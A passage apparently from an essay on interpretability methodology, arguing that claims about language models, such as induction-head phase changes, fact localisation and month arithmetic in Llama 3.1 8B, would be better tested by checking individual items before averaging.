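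Checking individual items would have taken the least extra work. Olsson and colleagues had already recorded how well each snapshot of their models predicted 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They could have sorted these tokens by whether copying an earlier pair would predict them, then checked which group improved during the jump. Şahin and colleagues used essentially the same split in 2025, and the jump disappeared. Meng and colleagues had traced 1,000 facts one by one, so they could have edited a sample of the same facts at several layers and compared the results.

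For new claims about language models, the most practical checks are to ask whether the measure captures the ability in the title and to look at individual items before averaging. Testing these standards properly would mean scoring claims before anyone knows whether they will last. Feucht and colleagues' account of how Llama 3.1 8B adds months does fairly well on both checks, because copying a sum into a question about months usually produced the month they had predicted. If the standards are sound, that account should survive as a claim about Llama 3.1 8B, the only model its evidence covers. The idea that function vectors drive in-context learning in general is more likely to be revised, since most of its evidence comes from simple tasks with short answers.
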